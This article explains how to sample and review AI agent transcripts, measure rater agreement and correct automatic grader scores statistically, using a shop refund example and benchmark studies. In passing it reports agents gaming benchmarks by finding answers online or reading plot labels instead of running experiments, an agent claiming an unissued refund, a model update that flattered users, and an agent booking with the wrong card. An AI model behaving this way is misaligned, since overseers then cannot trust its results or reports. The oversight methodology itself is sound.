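# Human review of AI agent outputs: sampling, rubrics and the limits of automatic graders

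## What do human reviewers add to automatic checks?

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, calling tools and often changing data. Companies use agents to answer customers, write documents and update records. Software does most of the checking, with fixed programs testing the results and other language models scoring the work. In human review, people read some of what the agents did and record a verdict. People are slower and more expensive than either kind of software, so they read only a small share. A company must decide which share they read, what criteria they use, and how far to trust the automatic verdicts on the rest.

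### One refund, three graders

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI support agent about an $84 kettle that arrived cracked. The kettle was a birthday present, the party is on Saturday, and the customer has already written twice. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the refund policy, issues an $84 refund, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. Its last message apologises and says the money will arrive within ten working days.

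That complete attempt is one episode. Its transcript records every message, tool call and tool result. Its outcome is the state of the world afterwards, which here means whether the shop's database holds an $84 refund for that order. The two can disagree, because an agent can announce a refund that it never issued. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

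Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people, and gives an example set of automatic graders for a refund much like the one in the kettle episode. A code-based check is a fixed program that gives the same answer every time. In the example, the code-based checks confirm that the ticket has the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed", that the agent called the tools for verifying identity and sending a confirmation, that the refund was no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. The kettle episode passes all of them. The checks are cheap enough to run on every episode, but they are brittle. If the customer had accepted a replacement by courier, the test for a processed refund would have failed the episode even though the service was good.

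A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score another model's work. Anthropic's criteria for such a grader are that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The kettle episode probably meets these criteria too. A model grader can handle phrasing that no programmer anticipated, but its score may change from run to run, and it needs to be calibrated against human judgement.

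A reviewer can check all of this too, and may also notice that the customer still has no present for Saturday and that the agent never asked whether a replacement would be better. The automatic checks could not catch this because none of the criteria mentioned deadlines. A model grader may well apply a deadline criterion competently to thousands of episodes, but only after somebody has read an episode, noticed that the criterion was missing and written it down.

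A grader gives a false pass when it approves work that people reject, as with the kettle, and a false fail when it rejects work that people approve. Anthropic reports a false fail from a simulated airline booking, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result.

### The CORE-Bench correction

False fails can badly distort a published score. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, agents have to reproduce a published scientific paper's results from its code and data. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, but a researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test. The grader penalised an answer of 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With these faults fixed and a less constrained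 agent setup, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

Changing the scaffold (the software that wraps a model and supplies its tools) and manually checking the grading both raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, but the scaffold contributed more. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post, that replacing the standard scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Manual checking then raised it to 95%, as the team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online. Human corrections therefore account for 17 of the 53 points gained. The scaffold's effect varied by model. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, while the earlier Opus 4.1 did better with the old scaffold.

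The rounding fault came from how Kapoor's team set the range of accepted answers. They ran every task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around those results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so a tiny difference in the last decimal places counted as an error. Few people would have noticed when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored about 20%. Stronger agents reached more of these edge cases and solved tasks by correct methods that the designers had not expected. Kapoor concludes that manual checking matters most for the last unsolved tasks, where failures often come from errors in the grader.

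If reviewers check only the failures, their corrections can only raise the score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports many doubtful passes in the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench. One task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The labels were in the plotting script, so the agent could read them there and pass a check that compares only answers, without running the experiment.

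In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark that tests customer service agents with simulated customers. They looked first for tasks that almost every agent failed, asked model graders whether the failures were deserved, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine where the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise occurred because the search for faults began with tasks that agents had failed, but a benchmark with faults in half its tasks is still a poor basis for deciding whether an agent can handle refunds.

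### Four jobs for reviewers

Human reviewers may read transcripts to discover unknown kinds of failure, measure quality, validate automatic graders, or decide hard cases. A batch of episodes that suits one of these purposes usually doesn't suit the others.

To discover new kinds of faults, reviewers need varied transcripts and very little structure. In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advise against starting with a detailed rubric (the written criteria for a verdict), because reviewers who are busy ticking off items overlook whatever is not on the list. Instead, the reviewer writes free-form notes about anything that looks wrong from the customer's side, including faults the model didn't cause, such as a missing tracking link that the agent had no means to fetch. Similar notes are then grouped into categories.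 Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied transcripts, and they want a person to annotate at least 30 before an AI assistant suggests anything, because early suggestions bias the reader. The reviewer stops when new transcripts no longer add or change a category.

During discovery, even a vague unease can be a finding. OpenAI's testers, for example, felt that something was off about a 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users. Software can also help with discovery. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used automated analysis on the logs of 21,730 agent runs and found some agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and others booking flights with the wrong credit card. A discovery batch can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because its outputs are picked for variety.

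To measure quality, a team needs a random sample, a fixed rubric and a plain verdict such as pass or fail. If it deliberately reads more of some kinds of episode, it has to correct for this with sampling weights. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a team can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more if reviewers find no violations in about 75 transcripts, assuming they catch 80% of violations. At a true rate of 5%, a reviewer would find a violation in any one transcript with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the chance of finding none in 75 is 0.96 to the power of 75, or just under 5%. Estimating the rate itself takes more transcripts. About 200 give a margin of less than five percentage points either way if the true rate is under 10%, and of about eight points if it is 40%.

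The number of failures in a sample matters more than the sample's size when a team validates a grader. The team uses the reviewer's final verdicts as reference labels and compares them with the grader's verdicts on the same episodes. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed violations to estimate how many their automatic scanners caught. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, reviewers would need to read about 1,000 transcripts chosen at random to find that many. The team therefore aimed for 25 transcripts that the scanners had flagged and 25 that they had not, from each benchmark, but still had trouble reaching 100 violations. Reviewers should apply the same criteria as the grader and ideally record a verdict before they see the grader's. In this study they could see the scanners' output, which may have biased some of their verdicts towards it.

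Hard cases become apparent when reviewers disagree or when an agent meets a situation that the policy's writers had not thought of. In one of Mohl's examples, an agent on a hacking benchmark used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. Both scanners flagged this, but neither they nor the human grader could classify it with confidence as a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. A bigger sample would not help here, because somebody has to decide what the test is for. Adjudication means settling such a disagreement with a recorded, reasoned decision. *AI Evals* recommends that reviewers first label the case independently, then work out which part of the rubric caused the disagreement and add a rule or an example to cover it. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and writes down why. Many smaller companies can let one expert make the final decision from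 the start.

### How much do two raters agree?

Raw agreement is the share of episodes on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and can mislead when nearly everything passes, because two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater passes an episode, then

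$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In each of the two invented samples below, two reviewers graded 100 refund episodes and had 84% raw agreement.

| | Mostly good episodes | Evenly mixed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 42 |
| Both fail | 4 | 42 |
| Only reviewer A passes | 8 | 8 |
| Only reviewer B passes | 8 | 8 |
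| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78.9% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

In the mostly good sample, each reviewer passes 88% of episodes. Two people passing episodes at that rate without reading them would agree on a pass 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and on a fail 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12), for a total of 78.9% after rounding. The actual reviewers agree 84% of the time, about 5 points above chance out of a possible 21, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.24. In the mixed sample, chance agreement is 50% and the reviewers agree 84% of the time, 34 points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives 0.68.

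The low kappa in the mostly good sample reflects real disagreement about which episodes fail. Reviewer B agrees with only 4 of the 12 failures that reviewer A marks in that sample, compared with 42 of 50 in the mixed sample. That difference matters to a shop that wants to catch bad refunds. But kappa also depends heavily on the mix of episodes, so comparing it across samples with different failure rates is risky. The teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing the positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study.

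Real labels show the same pattern. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), two model graders labelled the causes of failure in 360 runs. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a hallucination drove the decision, with a kappa of 0.25, and 93% of the time on whether a robot shared information too late, with a kappa of 0.78. Two people labelled 12 of the runs, and neither marked a hallucination as decisive. Kappa for that label was undefined because chance agreement was already 100%.

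Gwet (2008) proposed the AC1 coefficient as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It keeps the form of the equation but calculates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of passes. AC1 is 0.80 for the mostly good sample and 0.68 for the mixed one. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe it as the most robust of the alternatives for dealing with this paradox. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that AC1 and kappa compare raw agreement with conceptually different things. Their objection has force, because two reviewers who each passed 88% of episodes at random would have an expected kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.73. It seems safer to publish the four counts alongside whichever coefficient a team prefers.

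If a model grader replaces reviewer B, and A's verdicts are the reference labels, the same table gives two error rates. In the mostly good sample, the grader passes 8 of the 12 episodes that A rejects, a false pass rate of 67%, and fails 8 of the 88 that A approves, a false fail rate of 9%. In the mixed sample, both rates are 16%. Agreement is 84% in both samples, so that figure alone is weak evidence in favor of a grader.

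### The limits of human review

Reading transcripts takes a long time. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial agents, spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each one. *Counsel* (2026) reports averages of about 20 minutes for a τ-Bench conversation and 30 for a data-analysis coding task. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 200 transcripts needed for a decent estimate of quality would take about 67 hours. A validation study might have to screen 1,000, which would take one person more than eight working weeks.

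Shortcuts in human review also have drawbacks. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines failed runs by search agents. These runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so a language model first proposed where the errors might be. Annotators checked every proposal and could discard it, but they started from the model's suggestions. Only one annotator reviewed each case, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated.

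Reviewers' consistency depends a great deal on what they judge. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students judged whether agents operating a computer had fully completed their tasks, and reached kappas between 0.77 and 0.88. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), students had to find where a failed run had first gone wrong. Pairs agreed on the responsible role in the system 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs the answers were more than 20 steps apart. Human labels for whether a run succeeded therefore deserve a good deal more trust than labels for where it first went wrong.

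Reviewers also miss things. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human graders may have missed violations, particularly in long transcripts full of code, and some of the faults their scanners found would have been hard for an unaided person to spot. Anthropic lists fatigue, differences between reviewers and inconsistent coverage among the drawbacks of manual reading. Even a tireless reader can miss rare faults by reading only a sample. If an agent sends one refund in every thousand to the wrong account, a random sample of 200 episodes has only an 18% chance of containing at least one case.

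## Which outputs should people read?

Reviewers who read only suspicious episodes find far more failures per hour than reviewers who read at random. But the failure rate among suspicious episodes is a poor estimate of the rate among all episodes. A team can still estimate the overall rate from an uneven selection if every episode had a known, nonzero chance of being read. The common ways of choosing episodes differ mainly in whether they meet this condition.

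### Five ways to choose

In a simple random sample, every episode has the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate is a fair estimate of the rate in all the traffic. Reviewers may also find faults nobody thought to look for. But they spend most of their time on episodes where nothing went wrong. If 4% of episodes fail, 200 transcripts will contain about eight failures, and very rare faults probably won't appear.

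Stratified sampling divides the episodes into groups, or strata, such as refunds, delivery questions and account changes, and draws a separate random sample from each. This ensures that people review some episodes from small but important groups. The overall estimate is also more precise if the episodes within each stratum resemble one another, as *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains for search results. Reviewers can estimate a failure rate for each stratum and, with the right weights, for all episodes. They can still miss rare faults inside a stratum, and every extra stratum needs enough reviews. A shop that spread 200 reviews evenly over 20 strata would have ten for each, too few for a precise estimate of any stratum's failure rate. Pinterest found fine strata impractical when people did all the labelling.

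Risk-based sampling picks episodes where a failure is more likely or would do more harm, such as those with large refunds, very long conversations or repeated tool calls. *AI Evals* recommends such signals for finding rare failures, but warns that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality and that a classifier favours the kinds of problems it can already detect. If reviewers read only high-risk episodes, the failure rate they report applies only to those episodes. Weighting cannot extend it to the others, because they had no chance of being selected.

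Complaints help reviewers find failures that customers noticed and cared about. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A customer who receives the same refund twice has little reason to report it, while another may complain about a refusal that was correct. Reviewers can't estimate the failure rate from complaints, because the number of complaints also depends on how readily people complain. A more prominent feedback button could double that number even if the agent stayed the same. Drug regulators' guidance likewise advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to decide how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

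In disagreement-based sampling, people read the episodes where two automatic graders give different verdicts or where one grader's verdict is uncertain. This is a good way to find unclear lines in a rubric and faults in the graders, but it misses errors the graders share, such as passing the episode with the cracked kettle.

Choosing outputs by disagreement alone can't support an estimate of the failure rate either, but adding some random sampling can fix this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automatic text labelling, tested two related ways of choosing texts for human labels. One took only the texts on which the model was least confident, so the rest had no chance of selection. The other sampled texts in proportion to their predicted error and mixed in 10% uniform random sampling. The study added the random part for stability, but it also gives every text some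 chance of selection. A team that records those chances can correct for them when it estimates the failure rate.

### A worked example with 10,000 episodes

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 episodes in a month and the automatic checks flag 500 of them. Reviewers read 100 random transcripts from the flagged group and 100 from the unflagged group.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
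| Episodes | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Transcripts read | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Failures found | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Episodes that each transcript represents | 5 | 95 | |
| Estimated failures | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Estimated failure rate | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |

The reviewers found 42 failures in 200 transcripts, a raw rate of 21%. That is more than five times too high, because half the transcripts came from a group that makes up only 5% of the traffic. To correct for this, the team gives each transcript an inclusion weight, which is one divided by its chance of selection. A flagged episode had a chance of 100 in 500, so it represents 5 episodes, and an unflagged one represents 95. Equivalently, the team can multiply each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic:

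$$\hat{p} = 0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.039$$

Of the estimated 390 failures, 190 (49%) were never flagged. A team that read only flagged episodes would not know about them.

The estimate of 190 rests on two observed failures. If the reviewers had found one, the estimated total would have been 295, and if they had found three, it would have been 485. One more failure in the flagged group would have added only five. The unflagged group also accounts for about 97% of the variance of the overall estimate. A group with share $W$ of the traffic, failure rate $p$ and $n$ reviews contributes $W^2p(1-p)/n$, which is 0.000006 for the flagged group and 0.000177 for the unflagged group. The standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate) is 1.35 percentage points. Reading another 100 flagged transcripts would reduce it only to 1.34, while reading another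 100 unflagged ones would reduce it to 0.97.

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 1.2% to 6.6%. This formula works poorly with so few failures, and with none the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small evaluations and found that with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For the unflagged group, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%, or about 50 to 665 failures. Combining the Wilson intervals for both groups gives an overall range of roughly 2.5% to 8.7%, so the true rate could be more than twice the estimate.

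Real reviews produce intervals just as wide. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, raters found 3 safety failures among 90 of one model's cases, with an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. They also found 6 failures in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under another, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.116).

In the shop's example, a simple random sample of 200 transcripts would have had a standard error of 1.37 points, almost the same as the equal split. But it would have given the team only about 8 failures to learn from, compared with 42 from the equal split. If the team cared only about the overall rate, it should read about 31 flagged and 169 unflagged transcripts, for a standard error of 1.11 points. This method, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's share of the reviews proportional to its size multiplied by the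 standard deviation of its results. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to groups in which an automatic grader's scores vary more, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that strata based on a grader's reliability can save up to 12.9% of human reviews.

### When reviewers find no failures

Finding no failures does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random transcripts contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

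$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which is called the rule of three. After 300 random reviews without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. In the shop's example, if reviewers had found no failures in the 100 unflagged transcripts, the rate in that group could still have been about 3%, or 285 unseen failures.

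The rule holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of failures, as Mohl and colleagues assumed, the limit after 300 clean reviews rises to 1.25%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a clean result to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

Very rare failures take too many reviews to rule out. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, reviewers need about 3,000 clean reviews, or 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. A clean sample is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against very rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 test prompts with no harmful answers shift the odds by a factor of about 14 towards a harm rate of 0.5% and away from 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards 0.05% and away from 0.1%.

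### Reading until nothing new appears

Reviewers looking for new kinds of failure stop when further transcripts add none, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) showed how to calculate it for interviews. The researcher counts the themes in the first four to six interviews, then the new themes in the next two or three. If the second count is no more than 5% of the first, the researcher may stop. A stricter version requires no new themes at all.

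A team could adapt this method to transcripts by using larger batches. If the first 30 transcripts contain 12 kinds of failure and the next ten add one more, the addition equals 8% of the original 12, and the team continues. If the following ten add none, it stops. Guest and his co-authors caution that meeting the threshold does not guarantee saturation.

The rule works well for common failures. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) report in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* that 14 interviews give a 95% chance of hearing a theme that one person in five would mention. By the same calculation, 100 random transcripts have a 95% chance of including a failure that affects 3% of episodes. The chance falls to 63% if the failure affects 1% of episodes, and to 10% if it affects 0.1%.

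Rare kinds of failure can also add up. If 20 kinds each affect one episode in a thousand, together they affect about 2% of episodes. Even if the reviewers have seen none of them so far, there is an 82% chance that the next ten transcripts will contain none either, in which case the team will stop reading.

Hasty notes make this worse. Weller and her co-authors studied 28 sets of interviews that asked people to list everything they could think of on a subject, and found that saturation came sooner when each person contributed less. Ten people who listed freely produced 95% of the most salient ideas, but only 53% when the analysis counted only three answers from each person. *AI Evals* advises beginners to note the first failure in each transcript, since early errors often cause later ones. This saves time but probably also makes the list of failures look complete too early.

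Software testers have a better way to estimate what they haven't found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows the Good–Turing estimate from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species they have yet to see. A team reading transcripts can divide the number of failure kinds it has seen exactly once by the number of transcripts read. If four kinds have each appeared once in 100 random transcripts, the next transcript has about a 4% chance of showing a new kind. *STADS* (2018) uses this approach to estimate the remaining risk of a security flaw even when testers have found none. The estimate requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a batch chosen for variety, and it doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are.

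For rare and serious failures, deliberate tests are a better use of time than reading more outputs. The shop could create two test customers with the same name and see whether the agent refunds the right one. In Kaur's invented example, a test provokes harm 90% of the time if a system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. If the unsafe system fails on one ordinary prompt in a thousand, one run of the test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to real customers.

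### What should count as one observation?

A failure rate can be per message, episode, customer or task, and the choice can change the number a lot. If 1% of an agent's messages contain an error and the errors are independent, almost 10% of ten-message episodes contain at least one. Messages are a sensible unit for judging tone or finding false statements, and episodes for judging whether the agent handled a request properly. Customers are a better unit when one problem leads to several contacts, as with the kettle buyer who had already written twice. Tasks are the natural unit for a fixed test that compares versions of an agent.

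The team should also sample the same unit that it reports on, or correct for the difference. A randomly chosen message is ten times as likely to come from a 40-message conversation as from a four-message one. A random sample of episodes similarly overrepresents customers who write often.

Repeated episodes of one task raise a further problem, because they tend to have similar results. An agent that misreads the policy on opened headphones will probably do so in most attempts at that task, so a second attempt adds less information than a first attempt at a different task. The intraclass correlation, $r$, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, each attempt is as informative as a new task, and at 1, every attempt at the same task has the same result. With $m$ episodes per task, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design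 effect, which Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain for students taught in groups:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

| 400 episodes from | $r$ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
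|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | any | 1 | 400 |
| 200 customers, 2 episodes each | 0.3 | 1.3 | 308 |
| 50 tasks, 8 runs each | 0.304 | 3.13 | 128 |
| 50 tasks, 8 runs each | 0.5 | 4.5 | 89 |
| 50 tasks, 8 runs each | 0.774 | 6.42 | 62 |

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with 64 runs per question. They regard a high correlation as good because it means the agent behaves consistently, but that consistency also makes repeated runs less worth reading for a reviewer. They also show that 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each, if tasks vary five times as much as runs do.

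Its formula for the error of an overall score nevertheless divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this and recommends averaging the results for each question before calculating the error across questions. Related questions need a similar correction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages and 0.44 when he ignored them. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers another option, which is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole groups. Both approaches need a fair number of groups, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the standard minimum.

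A team that randomly samples individual episodes from last month's traffic doesn't need this correction to estimate that month's failure rate, even if some customers appear twice. *GYROval*, citing Abadie and colleagues, notes that the need for the correction depends on how the sample was drawn, and that correlation within groups is not enough to require it. The team does need it if they pick customers at random and then read all of their episodes.

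### A weekly review plan

*AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 transcripts every two to four weeks and reading 10 to 20 a week in between, mostly unusual ones. A team can also spread the larger review over the weeks, so that it always has a current random sample. If the shop has 20 hours a week for review and each transcript takes 20 minutes, it could read 60 a week, with 40 chosen at random and 20 targeted.

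At the end of the week, a program picks 40 episodes at random from all the traffic, including flagged episodes. The targeted batch might contain eight flagged episodes, four complaints, four disagreements between graders and four large refunds. Reviewers read the two batches mixed together without knowing why each episode was selected, and the team records the reason and the chance of selection. If an episode is in both batches, reviewers read it once and it counts in both.

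Only the random batch contributes to the reported failure rate. One week's batch gives a very rough estimate, since two failures in 40 transcripts have a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 16.5%. Eight weeks give 320 transcripts, and if none of them fails, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. The team should start a new count after a major change to the agent, and weight the weeks by traffic if it varies a lot.

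The targeted batch should change as the team learns. If the random sample reveals a new kind of failure, reviewers can search for more examples of it the following week. If new kinds keep appearing first in the random sample, the flags are missing too many failures. After an incident or a major update, *AI Evals* advises a fresh round of error analysis, for which 100 new transcripts is a reasonable target. To validate a grader, a team will usually need a separate selection with more failures.

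The weekly rate can also change because customers' requests change, for instance when people return unwanted presents in January. To isolate changes in the agent, the team can run each new version on a fixed comparison set of tasks, which also makes the comparison more precise. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference.

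A comparison set becomes less useful as products, policies and customers change, and as the agent learns to pass everything in it. Anthropic moves tasks that agents have mastered into a regression suite, where nearly everything should pass and a drop in the pass rate means something has broken. A shop with 100 comparison tasks might replace 20 each quarter, moving the easiest into a regression suite and adding recent failures and ordinary episodes from the random sample. When the returns policy changes, somebody should immediately recheck the expected answers to all the affected tasks.

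Scores on the old and new tasks aren't directly comparable, so when the team replaces tasks, it should run the current agent on both sets. If the agent passes 92 of the old tasks and 85 of the new ones, the new set is probably harder, and later versions should be compared with 85. The fresh run also makes the next comparison fairer. Some tasks were added because the agent failed them, and some of those failures were due to chance. Without a rerun, the next version could score higher on those tasks even if it were no better.

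## How can automatic scores reduce the number of human reviews?

A grader can score all 10,000 of the shop's monthly episodes, while reviewers have time for perhaps 200. The shop wants to know what share of the episodes reviewers would pass if they read every one. Human verdicts on a random sample give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The grader's pass rate is more precise, but it is usually wrong, and grading more episodes doesn't correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of bad work and fails 10% of good work. Such a grader reports a pass rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%, and 84% when the true rate is 90%, so a real improvement of 40 points would appear as 24.

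Automatic scores and human reviews work better together than alone. A team can use the scores to choose which episodes people read, or to adjust the estimate after people have read them.

### Sorting and correcting

Suppose reviewers read 200 random episodes that the grader has also judged:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers pass | 138 | 2 | 140 |
| Reviewers fail | 38 | 22 | 60 |
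| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Reviewers pass 70% of the sample and the grader passes 88% of it. But the grader passes 90% of all 10,000 episodes, so the sample is probably slightly worse than the month as a whole, and 70% is probably a little low as an estimate of the month's pass rate.

One remedy is to treat the episodes that the grader passed and those that it failed as two strata. The stratified human mean is

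$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

where $W_h$ is a stratum's share of all episodes and $\bar{y}_h$ is the share of its sampled episodes that reviewers passed. Reviewers passed 78.4% of the episodes that the grader passed (138 of 176) and 8.3% of those that it failed (2 of 24). The estimate is therefore 0.9 × 0.784 + 0.1 × 0.083, or 71.4%. The grader only sorts the episodes, and every verdict in the averages comes from a person. A poor grader makes the strata less useful, but it doesn't bias the result. If the grader gives scores between 0 and 1, the team can rank the episodes by score, cut the list into five or ten strata, and draw a random sample from each.

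The other remedy is to correct the human average directly:

$$\hat{\theta}_b = \bar{y} + b\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the reviewers' pass rate in the sample, $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ are the grader's average scores for all episodes and for the sample, and $b$ sets the strength of the correction. Full correction, with $b = 1$, gives 70 + (90 − 88) = 72%. This equals the grader's overall 90% minus the 18 points by which it scored the sample too high. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which measures a model's average error on a small labelled sample and removes that error from the model's predictions for everything. A refinement, PPI++, estimates the best $b$ from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) explains that $b$ is near 0 when the grader's scores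 add no information and near 1 when they are accurate.

In this example, $b = 0.70$ gives the most precise estimate, 71.4%, which equals the stratified mean. They match because, with a pass-or-fail grader, the best weight is the difference between the human pass rates in the two strata (78.4% minus 8.3%), which makes the two methods the same calculation. With finer scores the results differ a little, and a team can also combine the methods by correcting the average within each stratum.

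Both methods need random samples, of all episodes or of each stratum. Correction also needs a grader that the team tuned on other data. If someone rewrites the grader's prompt after looking at the 200 human verdicts, the grader will probably do better on those episodes than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal tweaks of this kind as cheating.

### Correcting with known error rates

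A third method uses the grader's false pass rate, $f_p$, and its false fail rate, $f_f$. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate. The grader's overall pass rate $p$ is a mixture of good episodes that it passes correctly and bad ones that it passes by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model graders:

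$$p = \theta(1-f_f) + (1-\theta)f_p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{\theta} = \frac{p - f_p}{1 - f_p - f_f}$$

In the shop's sample, the grader passed 38 of 60 bad episodes (63.3%) and failed 2 of 140 good ones (1.4%). Correcting its 90% pass rate on all episodes for these errors gives a true rate of 0.267 ÷ 0.352, or 75.7%.

This is well above 72%, although the data are the same. The results differ because error-rate correction is equivalent to the earlier formula with $b$ equal to one divided by the denominator (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Here, $b = 2.84$.

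| Method | $b$ | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0 | 70.0% | 3.2 points |
| Two strata, or the most precise correction | 0.70 | 71.4% | 2.8 points |
| Full correction | 1 | 72.0% | 2.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 2.84 | 75.7% | 5.7 points |

The right estimate for the shop depends on where the 200 labels came from. If they are a random sample of this month's episodes, the gap between 88% and 90% is due to chance. Error-rate correction multiplies that chance difference by 2.84, so its estimate is less precise than one that ignores the grader.

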